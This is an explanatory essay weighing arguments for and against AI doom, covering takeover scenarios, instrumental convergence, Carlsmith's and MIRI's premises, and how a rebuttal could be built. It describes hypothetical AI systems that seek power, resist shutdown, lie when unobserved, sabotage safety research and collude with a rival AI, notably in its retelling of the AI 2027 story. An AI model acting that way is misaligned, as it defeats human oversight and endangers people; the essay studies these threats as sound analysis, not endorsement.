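# Can the Arguments Against AI Doom Be Stated as a Systematic Rebuttal?

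## The argument for AI doom, premise by premise

AI doom means that artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Some researchers think this will probably happen unless governments intervene. Others think the chance is small but large enough to deserve serious work, and some dismiss it. Books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) explain the concern at length, and a later public statement ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, whom MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) describes as the three most cited living scientists in the field. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that has studied the subject for two decades and holds one of the most pessimistic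 views of it.

Critics have raised many objections to the argument for AI doom, but most attack only one step each, such as the claim that AI will have goals of its own or that it could win a conflict with humanity. It is less clear whether these objections can be combined into a systematic rebuttal that answers the main routes to doom together. That depends first on what the argument claims at each step, and its supporters have worded it in several ways.

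A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI doom, and the figure means little unless they specify the outcome and the period it covers. Published estimates range from under 1% to over 90%. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments don't respond aggressively in the near term, but gives no end date.

### Three basic terms

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some versions of the argument require less. The argument in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) requires only systems that outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy.

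A system is goal-directed if it chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, across many situations. The term implies nothing about feelings. MIRI's standard example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its plan whenever an opponent blocks it but never stops playing to win. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and Stockfish has it only on a chessboard. Carlsmith counts the Go program AlphaGo as a planner, but not thermostats or balls rolling downhill. The systems that worry him would also have what he calls strategic awareness, meaning they would understand the world well enough to predict, about as accurately as a person could, what would happen if people tried to turn them off.

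A misaligned system has goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. It may pursue those goals very well, unlike an incompetent trading program that has the right goal but loses money because it misjudges a stock. Carlsmith compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company, and incompetence to an employee giving a poor presentation. Misalignment also comes in degrees, and the argument for doom needs a far worse case than a system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much, which Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* would still be misaligned.

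### The six premises

Each premise below takes the earlier ones for granted.

1. Capability: people will build AI much more capable than today's, able to outperform the best humans at the kinds of work that bring power.
2. Goal: this AI will be goal-directed.
3. Misalignment: its goals will be badly wrong, so far from what its developers intended that they leave little room for human interests.
4. Power: it will therefore seek power over people.
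5. Defeat: it will succeed, despite human efforts to stop it.
6. Loss: the result will be a catastrophe, because humanity will be extinct or will have lost control of its future for good.

The case for the capability premise rests on incentives and physics. The leading companies say they want to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and they expect to profit from it. No known physical law limits AI to the human level. Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern chip's clock runs about ten million times faster, and a computer does not have to fit inside a skull. MIRI cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human in three days, without access to human games. MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range in science and engineering too, without stopping there.

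The main argument for the goal premise is that goal-directed AI would be useful, because customers want AI that can finish long, complicated jobs with little supervision. MIRI goes further and holds that solving problems over a long time horizon is essentially the same as goal-directed behavior, since a system that runs a large engineering project has to notice obstacles, revise its plans and keep coming back to the aim. Carlsmith, who is more cautious, puts most weight on usefulness but warns that people have a poor record of guessing which human abilities a machine needs for a task. He adds that training a general planner and then adapting it may be the most efficient way to automate many tasks at once, and that planning may emerge in a system that nobody designed as a planner, such as one trained to predict text.

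The misalignment premise comes from how developers build modern AI. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's behavior scores well, rather than writing its goals in code, and they cannot read the numbers to find out what goals it has learned. More than one goal could produce the same good behavior in training. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that stays safe when a very capable system carries it to extremes, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic problem and supports its case with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, but it gave them a taste for sugar and fat, which served them well until they invented junk food.

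Supporters add that greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal. They cite the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a program that plays chess to lose. Making the program smarter would not make it play to win. The thesis concerns only what is possible in principle. Intelligence and decent goals could still tend to go together in practice, so the claim that advanced AI will *probably* have bad goals needs support from facts about training.

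The power premise depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that some means serve almost any final goal, so many agents will pursue them. Whatever a system is trying to achieve, it will usually achieve more if nobody switches it off or changes its goal, and if it has more computing power and money. Bostrom's list of such means also includes better cognitive abilities and better technology. Carlsmith cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AIs played hide-and-seek in a simulated space containing blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves with blocks, the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp and lock it away first. Carlsmith doubts how much planning went on in this toy environment, but the experiment does show that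 AIs can learn to control resources without being directly rewarded for it.

Thorstad notes that the usual definition of instrumental convergence treats two claims as one: that power would help an agent reach its goals, and that the agent will therefore pursue it. The hide-and-seek result is relevant to both, but only where the stakes are small. The argument for doom requires a still stronger claim, that AI will pursue power to a degree that disempowers everyone.

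On defeat, MIRI offers what it considers a minimum picture of superintelligence: a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that the nation's technology would advance more slowly than that, because experiments take time, but still expects the outcome to resemble a modern army meeting an eleventh-century one. Carlsmith argues less dramatically that power-seeking systems could copy themselves, break into computers, earn or steal money, pay or deceive human helpers, and take over automated factories and weapons. But he insists that systems that seek power would still face obstacles to gaining it on a large scale, and that being better than humans is far from being all-powerful.

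The argument for the last premise depends on the kind of loss. For extinction, MIRI argues that an indifferent AI could find other uses for the matter and energy in the air, water, food and sunlight people live on, and that people would also threaten it because they could build a rival. If humanity survives but loses control, the premise includes a value judgment. Carlsmith follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilization. He grants that AI systems might have moral claims and that sharing power with them might one day be right, but he objects to machines forcing that path on humanity before anyone has understood the choice.

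### The speed claim

None of the six premises is about pace, so many supporters add the speed claim, which is that capability will rise too fast for people to notice and correct failures. The mechanism they usually propose is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. Carlsmith warns against conflating several ideas. Progress can be fast without such a loop, and a loop can slow down. Fast progress can also follow the earlier trend, and it need not leave any one company or system far ahead of the rest.

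Some versions of the argument use the speed claim to support two of the premises. It supports the misalignment premise because developers would lose the chance to learn from mistakes. Engineers normally get complex systems to work by failing and trying again, but MIRI holds that with superintelligence they would have to solve many problems "on the first critical try", because some failures would leave nobody to try again. The speed claim supports the defeat premise because one system would gain a large lead before anyone else had built defenses.

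A version without the speed claim has to explain why people would watch the danger grow and not fix it. Carlsmith addresses this. He expects that weaker systems would give "warning shots", such as an AI caught lying or trying to get out of its test environment, and that these would help. But punishing a system for lying may teach it to lie only when it won't be caught. More capable systems will also be better at judging when to behave, so the warnings may become rarer while the problem remains. And the least cautious developers may continue whatever the others do. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is still getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The comparison is imperfect, as he says, but it shows that people may not respond in time even when a problem grows slowly.

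### Three published versions

The six premises put in common terms several arguments that their authors divide up differently. The table compares three of these arguments: Carlsmith's six premises, the "basic case" that Grace (2022) sets out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, and MIRI's essay. Numbers refer to each author's own steps.

| | Carlsmith | Grace | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
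| Capability | 1: building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070; 2: there are strong incentives to build it | Assumed at the start | 1: no ceiling at the human level |
| Goal | Part of the definition in 1, supported under 2 | I: any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed | 2: superintelligence is very likely to be goal-oriented |
| Misalignment | 3: AI that will not seek power is much harder to build than attractive AI that will | II: the outcomes it aims at are about as bad as an empty universe | 3: superintelligence is very likely to pursue the wrong goals |
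| Power | 3 and 4: some deployed systems seek power and do great damage | A reason given under II | 4: such an AI has a motive to wipe people out |
| Defeat | 5: the power-seeking grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | III: such systems can take control of the future | 4: it is able to do so |
| Loss | 6: disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Part of II and III | 4: the outcome is extinction |
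| Speed claim | Not needed | One of two routes under III | Used under 3 and 4 |

Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He estimates how likely each premise is if all the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gave him about 5% for an existential catastrophe of this kind by 2070, a figure he later raised to over 10%. His third premise covers only misalignment that leads to power-seeking, and only in situations that a system will actually meet after release. To show why, he describes an AI that runs an electrical grid and, in certain storms, wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. The system is misaligned and may do serious harm, but it does nothing to gain power or resist correction, so it cannot threaten the whole future.

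Other writers have divided his argument differently. Thorstad gives the premises one- or two-word labels and treats them as unconditional claims. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists situational awareness as a separate precondition: some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, states the case in order to look for gaps in it, and her counterarguments make up most of the essay. Her version is the most compact. It supposes that people build superhuman AI, and so takes no position on whether or when they will. Her second step uses instrumental convergence as a reason why most goals would be disastrous, since nearly any goal gives a system some reason to control everything. An objection to instrumental convergence therefore applies to her claim about goals, whereas in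 Carlsmith's argument it applies to the third and fourth premises. Her third step is broader than MIRI's because it allows for either rapid destruction or AI systems slowly accumulating power and resources.

MIRI published *The Problem* on its website in February 2025 and on LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, in August. The essay concerns only superintelligence, predicts extinction where Carlsmith predicts disempowerment, and ends with a fifth claim, that governments can still prevent the catastrophe through an effective worldwide ban on building superintelligence. In September, MIRI's co-founder and its president published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), which follows nearly the same steps. They predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like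 today's, but they do not forecast when it will arrive.

Kraus (2025) reviews the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and finds its argument vivid but short of a proof. He thinks it leaves open how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would win, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The first two questions correspond to the premises of misalignment and defeat, and the third to the speed claim. MIRI and Carlsmith also disagree most on these questions. Both accept the same chain of reasoning, but Carlsmith treats several links as open that MIRI treats as close to settled.

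### Four scenarios

The premises can come true in more than one way, and some routes to doom are possible even if several of them are false. Four scenarios cover most of what people on either side of the debate have in mind.

The first is sudden takeover by one system. AI research speeds up, one AI pulls far ahead, and it overpowers humanity before anyone can respond. The best-known illustration is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a fictional forecast in which an invented American company, OpenBrain, uses its AI to do AI research. By September 2027 it is running 300,000 copies of a system named Agent-4, each thinking roughly fifty times as fast as a person, and together they make a year's progress in algorithms every week. Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check, so it has come to treat the company's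 rules as a nuisance. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their safety work. But a Chinese rival is two months behind, and the oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 is so helpful to officials and generals that they give it more and more authority, including over a military build-up and a fast-growing economy of robot factories. It strikes a secret bargain with its Chinese counterpart, and a joint system replaces them both under cover of a peace treaty. In 2030 that system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote a second ending, in which the committee slows down and humans stay in control, and they present the whole scenario as one possible future among many. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AI with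 general human-level abilities, and that their median dates were somewhat later. In the story AI takes about a year to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task, but they think it plausible that this could happen up to about five times slower or faster.

*AI 2027* fits the label "sudden" only loosely. The jump in capability takes months, the AIs then spend more than two years gathering power by means that look lawful, and there are two AIs until near the end. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is closer to a pure example. As Kraus retells it, an AI named Sable secretly copies itself out of its company's control, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and improves itself into a superintelligence. When the story opens, Sable can already solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously hard problem in mathematics. That skill is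 relevant to the capability premise, while the rest of the story depends on the premises about goals and defeat.

In the second scenario, many systems take over after steady progress, without any one of them making a great leap or ruling the world. Carlsmith explains how this could happen with a thought experiment in which scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than people, keep them in a laboratory, and find that they will design vaccines or win elections for their keepers in return for food and entertainment. Someone would always have a pressing reason to use the chimpanzees, and anyone who refused would lose ground to those who used them. As their work spread into every part of life, some of the chimpanzees would get chances to take power for themselves. With AI, people might catch and correct many attempts to take power and still fail to solve the underlying problem. Carlsmith points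 out that humans came to dominate real chimpanzees without any one person ruling the Earth.

The third is gradual loss of control, which requires no takeover or plotting by AI. People and institutions hand decisions to AI because it makes them faster and better, until humans no longer steer the economy or the state and cannot take control back. Carlsmith observes that slower and less capable humans will increasingly slow down automated work, which gives firms one reason to remove them from it. Duncan Sabien argues in "Takeover Not Required" that society is likely to hand control to superintelligence willingly. Stewart and Bensinger point to his essay in a MIRI newsletter that has the same title as the book.

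The last is catastrophe caused by people using AI, where the AI may do exactly what its user wants. A terrorist group might use it to design a biological weapon, or a small faction might use it to seize permanent control of a country and then of the world. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention both kinds of risk in passing. An early model in their story could give substantial help to makers of bioweapons, and officials in Washington worry that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful. Misuse counts as AI doom only if it causes extinction or permanently ends humanity's control of its future, and most misuse would fall far short of that.

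| Scenario | Capability | Goal | Misalignment | Power | Defeat | Loss | Speed claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by one system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Takeover by many systems after steady progress | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Gradual loss of control without a takeover | Yes | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Catastrophe caused by people using AI | Yes, though a narrow skill may be enough | No | No | No | Changed: the people using the AI must succeed | Yes | No |

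"No" means that the scenario can happen without the premise, though the premise may still add to the danger. Misaligned goals would make a gradual loss of control worse, for instance, and rapid progress would make misuse harder to guard against. Only the capability and loss premises are necessary in all four scenarios. Refuting the goal premise would rule out both takeover scenarios but not the other two, and refuting the speed premise alone would rule out only the sudden takeover.

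## What a rebuttal must show

A rebuttal that covers all four scenarios will usually need to combine several objections. How much each objection contributes depends on its kind. Some give reasons to think a premise is false, while others show only that a particular argument for that premise is weak.

### Two kinds of objection

Almost every argument about the future of AI is defeasible, meaning that even if it supports its conclusion well, new information can remove that support. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways this can happen. In his example, an ornithologist named Herbert says that not all swans are white. This is a reason to give up the belief that all swans are white, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. Simon, who is very reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent. Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert may have been right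 by accident, but there is no longer much reason to take Herbert's word. Pollock calls Simon's remark an undercutting defeater.

A rebutting objection to an argument for AI doom is a reason to think that one of its premises is false. An undercutting objection is a reason to think that the support given for a premise fails, though the premise could still be true.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, analyzed the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and their material includes both rebutting and undercutting objections. The AI researcher Yann LeCun predicted that superintelligence would emerge gradually, through systems each a little smarter than the last, and that developers could add safeguards at every stage. If LeCun is right, the speed claim is false, so his is a rebutting objection. The investor Marc Andreessen objected that arguments for existential risk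 make no testable predictions, and that they contradict themselves by imagining an AI that can destroy the world but is limited enough to follow a rule blindly. These are undercutting objections. If Andreessen is right, the arguments he criticizes are bad, but AI could still be dangerous for reasons nobody has stated well.

Supporters of the doom argument use undercutting objections too. LeCun pointed out that countermeasures have followed every past technological breakthrough. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence, maintained that existential risks allow no second chance. If so, a history of mistakes that people recovered from is a poor guide. This objection removes one reason to expect countermeasures against AI to work, though it doesn't show that they would fail.

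On Pollock's account, a conclusion survives as long as one argument for it is undefeated. The goal premise, for instance, rests partly on the usefulness of goal-directed systems and partly on the possibility that planning will emerge in training without anyone intending it, so a critic who defeats one of these arguments still has to deal with the other. A critic who defeats every known argument for a premise has shown only that it is unproven. If a good rebutting objection and the argument for the premise are equally good, the result is a tie. Pollock compares this to hearing from one reliable person that it is raining and from another that it isn't. He thinks a listener with no other evidence should form no belief about whether it is raining.

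A single probability can hide the difference between an unproven premise and a false one. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a die. A player knows that one face has a star and that three others could have one. The player can reasonably answer one in six when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and four in six when asked whether one *could*. A rebutting objection is like turning over a hidden face and finding it blank. An undercutting objection is like learning that the known star may be a smudge, so the player no longer knows of any star, but four faces still could have one. CSET considers this kind of ignorance, rather than randomness, the main form of uncertainty about AI risk.

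### How low the probability has to go

A critic might want to show that doom is not certain, that its probability is under 10%, or that it is under 1%. The first claim is easy to establish, since one doubtful step in the argument for doom is enough, but it settles very little because almost nobody disputes it. Even MIRI's leadership does not claim that doom is certain.

The other two targets need real evidence, and Bayes' rule gives a rough measure of how much. Expressed as odds, a 50% probability of doom is 1 to 1, and a 10% probability is 1 to 9. To move from 50% to 10%, a person needs evidence that is nine times as likely if doom is not coming as if it is. The table gives this ratio for other starting points.

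| Starting probability of doom | Strength of evidence needed to reach 10% | Strength of evidence needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 891 |
| 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 20% | 2.25 | about 25 |

Lowering the probability of doom below 1% takes evidence eleven times as strong as lowering it below 10%, whatever the starting point. Undercutting objections alone will rarely be enough, because they cancel an argument for doom and return a person to the probability they held before hearing it. They produce a very low figure only for someone who started with one.

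The passage of time won't provide the evidence either. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about a forecasting contest on threats to humanity, asks which forecasters would be proved right if people were still alive in 2100, those who put the risk from AI at 3% or those who put it at 0.4%. Survival would hardly help to decide, because the first group gave it a 97% chance and the second 99.6%, so it would favor the lower forecast by a factor of only about 1.03. Support for a very low number has to come from evidence about how AI systems behave and how people respond to them.

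### Who has to prove what

If undercutting objections send people back to their starting probability, it matters a great deal what that probability should be. Skeptics usually say it should be very low. The philosopher Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives the standard reason: "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence." Big, sudden changes are rare, and the view he is examining, that AI will soon become superintelligent and transform the world within a few years, predicts the biggest and fastest change in history. Most forecasts of that kind have been wrong. But Williams knows of no knockdown argument against the view, and he thinks the skeptics' reasons show at most that its supporters are mistaken about speed and scale.

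The economist Tyler Cowen made a more sweeping case for low concern. He argued that nobody can foresee what AI will bring, just as nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would bring. He concluded that existential risk is one distant possibility among many and that people should press ahead. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect that it will be fine. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, he argued, people would be right to worry even though they had no idea what it was going to do.

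Alexander also doubts that we can get a base rate from history, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases. If we compare AI to major inventions since the start of agriculture, the base rate for killing humanity is about 0%. The rate is close to 100% if we compare AI to the dozen or so times when, by his count, a more intelligent human species replaced an older one. Neither comparison is close, because no earlier invention could make plans, and no earlier species designed its successor or could test it first.

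Alexander's own rule for total ignorance is also weak. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But he rightly objects when others list a hundred possible futures and give each 1%, because the answer then depends on how they divided up the possibilities. Applying his rule to doom has the same problem, because the 50% depends on choosing to divide the future into doom and everything else.

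Some people who worry about AI would put the burden of proof entirely on the optimists. They argue that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, so building something smarter than people shouldn't be presumed safe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests that this difference in starting points explains some of the disagreement. In 2023 the institute recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), and 11 specialists who were concerned about AI. The two groups read, debated and made forecasts for eight weeks, and each learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The skeptics tended to assume that the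 world changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which the concerned group was more willing to rely on.

The skeptics' 0.12%, however, is an estimate of something narrower than AI doom. Matthews (2024) reported in Vox that the forecasts covered extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stays below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. A world in which billions of people live comfortably under the permanent control of machines would not count. The skeptics did expect AI to replace humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world, with a median date of 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. The skeptics also gave a median probability of 90% that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly higher than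 the concerned group's.

No rule about the burden of proof can settle the debate, because each side's rule assumes a starting point that the other disputes. Anyone who says doom is likely has to support that, and so does anyone who puts it under 1%, which is also a confident claim about an unprecedented event. A rebuttal should therefore give its starting probability and defend the comparison behind it. How high the probability must be to justify action is a separate question. Many of the skeptics found their own forecasts worryingly high, and a person can reject the doom argument and still want precautions.

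### Where the two sides part

Koçak and her colleagues tried to find out which kinds of claim the two sides disagree about. They used language models to extract each guest's conclusions about AI risk, and the claims supporting them, from nearly 500 episodes of Fridman's podcast released between April 2018 and March 2026. The models sorted those claims into five types: present or past facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values.

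Of the conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The models paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, making 9,182 pairs, and classified 82% of them as contradictory. For each contradiction, they searched for the specific claims that conflicted. They then picked out the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled their other differences.

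| Type of claim | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers made such claims |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Facts | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Values | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Causes and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Disagreements about facts are the root only half as often as their share of the conversation would suggest, and definitions make up the small remainder. The count for facts may still be too high, because some disagreements that the models labeled factual are hardly about present facts. For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about whether the history of countermeasures applies to a disaster that nobody survives.

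So a critic is unlikely to persuade anyone with a longer list of things today's AI gets wrong. A rebuttal has to explain how something would prevent doom, or why a forecast is mistaken. On the optimistic side, ten speakers gave the most common mechanism, that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. On the pessimistic side, the most common was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for humans, which twelve speakers argued.

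The study covers only guests of a single host, so its percentages describe that podcast and not AI researchers or the public. Many of the conclusions are also several years old. Most of the speakers never debated each other, and a real debate would resolve some of their disagreements and raise new ones.

Relying on language models adds further uncertainty. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but they did not check the comparisons between speakers. Two models made those comparisons separately, and a third made the final decision. On existential risk, the first two both found 74% of the conflicts and agreed on exactly which claims clashed in only 60%. The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. It also fits the forecasting experiment, in which months of discussion revealed different expectations about the future but few differences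 in values.

### One popular argument, step by step

Writing an argument out in steps makes it easier to see what it could prove. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) does this for three arguments that often appear in the press. The researchers are mostly philosophers, though one works at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a pause in AI development. The paper focuses on extinction, which is narrower than AI doom.

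One of the three, the argument from human frailty, starts from the thought that AI is dangerous only in combination with human failings such as carelessness, ignorance and malice. Slightly shortened, it runs as follows:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where there is human frailty.
2. If so, reducing the relevant frailties can minimize or mitigate the risk.
3. Therefore reducing those frailties can minimize or mitigate the risk.
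4. There are good reasons to reduce them anyway.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.

The conclusion is that there is little need to spend significant resources on those scenarios. This follows if the steps are true. Step 4 is plausible, since careless engineering and bad regulation do harm in every industry.

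Step 5 is the most open to dispute. Swoboda and colleagues point out that people can work on both problems at once, and that they may need to study the extreme scenarios to learn which frailties matter most. Step 3 is also ambiguous. "Minimize or mitigate" could mean removing nearly all of the risk or only a tenth of it, and step 5 is reasonable only if the remaining risk is very small.

Step 1 is also doubtful. Several careful teams, working separately, might each publish harmless results that become dangerous when someone combines them. A defender can reply that failing to coordinate is itself a human frailty. But then every harm from technology counts as frailty, so step 1 becomes true by definition and no longer helps us decide what to fix.

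Even if all five steps of the frailty argument were true, none of the doom argument's six premises would be less likely, because the frailty argument's conclusion is about how to spend money and attention. It may be a good reason to regulate AI companies better, but it neither rebuts nor undercuts the doom argument.

### Six tests

A critic who wants to answer the whole doom argument should meet six conditions:

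1. Name the premise under attack, and attack its strongest version.
2. State how far the probability of the premise falls.
3. Cover all four scenarios.
4. Keep the parts of the rebuttal consistent with one another.
5. Fit the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.
6. State what evidence would overturn the rebuttal.

Critics who complain that talk of extinction distracts from the present harms of AI fail the first test because they name no premise. Their complaint is another of the three arguments that Swoboda and colleagues examine. They find little evidence for it, but even if it is correct, every premise could still be true. Critics can also name a premise but attack a weak version of it. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the idea that AI could cause extinction by asking, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" He suggested that people would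 then turn the computers off. That is an objection to the defeat premise, but supporters of the premise have in mind a system that expects people to try to turn it off and prepares for it. Schmidt has since said that AI does pose an existential risk, mainly through misuse.

Cowen's phrase "distant possibility" fails the second test. As Alexander notes, it could mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and these would justify very different policies. A rough range, such as "from likely to about one in four", would be enough. Without at least a range for each premise, nobody can multiply the probabilities or account for how the premises depend on one another.

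The psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" and advises against building one. This argument fails the third test because, at most, it addresses a sudden takeover by one system. Neither a gradual loss of control nor a catastrophe caused by people using AI requires such a machine.

Inconsistency is harder to spot, because each objection may look sensible by itself. The third argument that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct is that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which it could stop a dangerous AI. One is that a superintelligence would depend on people for electricity and chips, and some critics expect it to keep humanity alive for that reason. Another is that people could switch the system off. The first assumes an AI that plans for its own survival, and such an AI would be harder to switch off. A critic who relies on both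 has to explain why an AI with enough foresight to protect its suppliers would not also prevent them from switching it off.

Older rebuttals are most likely to fail the fifth test. Williams thinks a responsible skeptic can no longer call AI a fancy autocomplete or confidently predict that its main method is about to "hit a wall". In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Yudkowsky and Soares had used in their book to show how capable their fictional AI was. These results support the capability premise but don't establish whether such systems have goals of their own or would seek power, so objections to those premises need evidence about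 how recent systems behave.

The frailty argument fails the last test if its defenders count every counterexample as one more human failing, because then nothing could show they were wrong. The skeptics in the forecasting experiment, by contrast, said they would become more worried if an independent evaluator found by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The concerned group said they would worry less if no evaluator found this by then. But the institute calculated that the answer to this question, one of the best it found, should close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups.

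## Objections to the claim that advanced AI will be goal-directed

Goal-directedness comes in degrees, so people who accept the goal premise and people who reject it may be thinking of different systems. The table distinguishes three degrees that writers often treat as one.

| Degree | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Finishes a long job that someone assigned, then stops | A coding agent that spends hours repairing a program |
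| Stable goals | Works toward the same outcome in many situations, including unfamiliar ones | An agent that tries to raise one company's profits whatever job it is doing |
| Utility maximization | Scores every possible outcome on a single scale and always takes the action with the highest expected score | No physical system does this exactly |

Grace illustrates the range of goal-directedness with a thermostat. An ordinary one turns the heating on and off, and a better one might also control the windows. A system toward the far end takes every cost-effective opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire.

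Instrumental convergence is strongest in a utility maximizer, but exact maximization takes more computation than any physical system can perform. Grace therefore calls every real goal-directed thing, including people, a "pseudo-agent", meaning something that tends to bring about an outcome without taking every good opportunity to do so. The doom argument can't require exact maximization, since humans fall well short of it and still dominate every other species.

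The ability to complete tasks is not enough to support the takeover scenarios. A system that stops when the job is done has no obvious use for lasting power. Grace points out that someone who mainly wants to win their current timed chess game shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. The takeover scenarios require stable goals about outcomes distant enough to make power worth acquiring. Much of the dispute is about whether developers can build systems that complete tasks without having stable goals, and MIRI doubts they can.

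### The coherence argument

For about fifteen years, AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently intelligent system will behave like a utility maximizer because any other system would waste its resources. The standard illustration is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a dollar to swap an item for one it prefers. It starts with A and $10, and a trader makes it a series of offers.

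| Trade | Agent gives up | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $10 |
| 1 | A and $1 | C | $9 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | $8 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | $7 |

After three trades the agent has A again and is $3 poorer, even though each trade gave it something it preferred. The trader can continue until the agent runs out of money at the tenth trade. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, refusing to trade) was better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

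Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, sets out the general argument in three steps:

1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore sufficiently advanced AI can be represented as maximizing expected utility.

A utility function *u* gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

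EU(action) = Σ p(outcome given action) × u(outcome)

If an agent scores one outcome at 10 and another at 0, a gamble with a 50% chance of each has an expected utility of 5. An agent that maximizes expected utility would choose that gamble over a guaranteed outcome scored at 4.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent can be represented in this way if and only if its preferences meet four conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity, which the agent in the money pump violates, requires that an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Continuity requires that, if the agent ranks Y between X and Z, it prefers some gamble between X and Z to Y, and prefers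 Y to some other gamble between them.

From the conclusion, supporters usually go on to infer that advanced AI will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist attempts to change its goals.

### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

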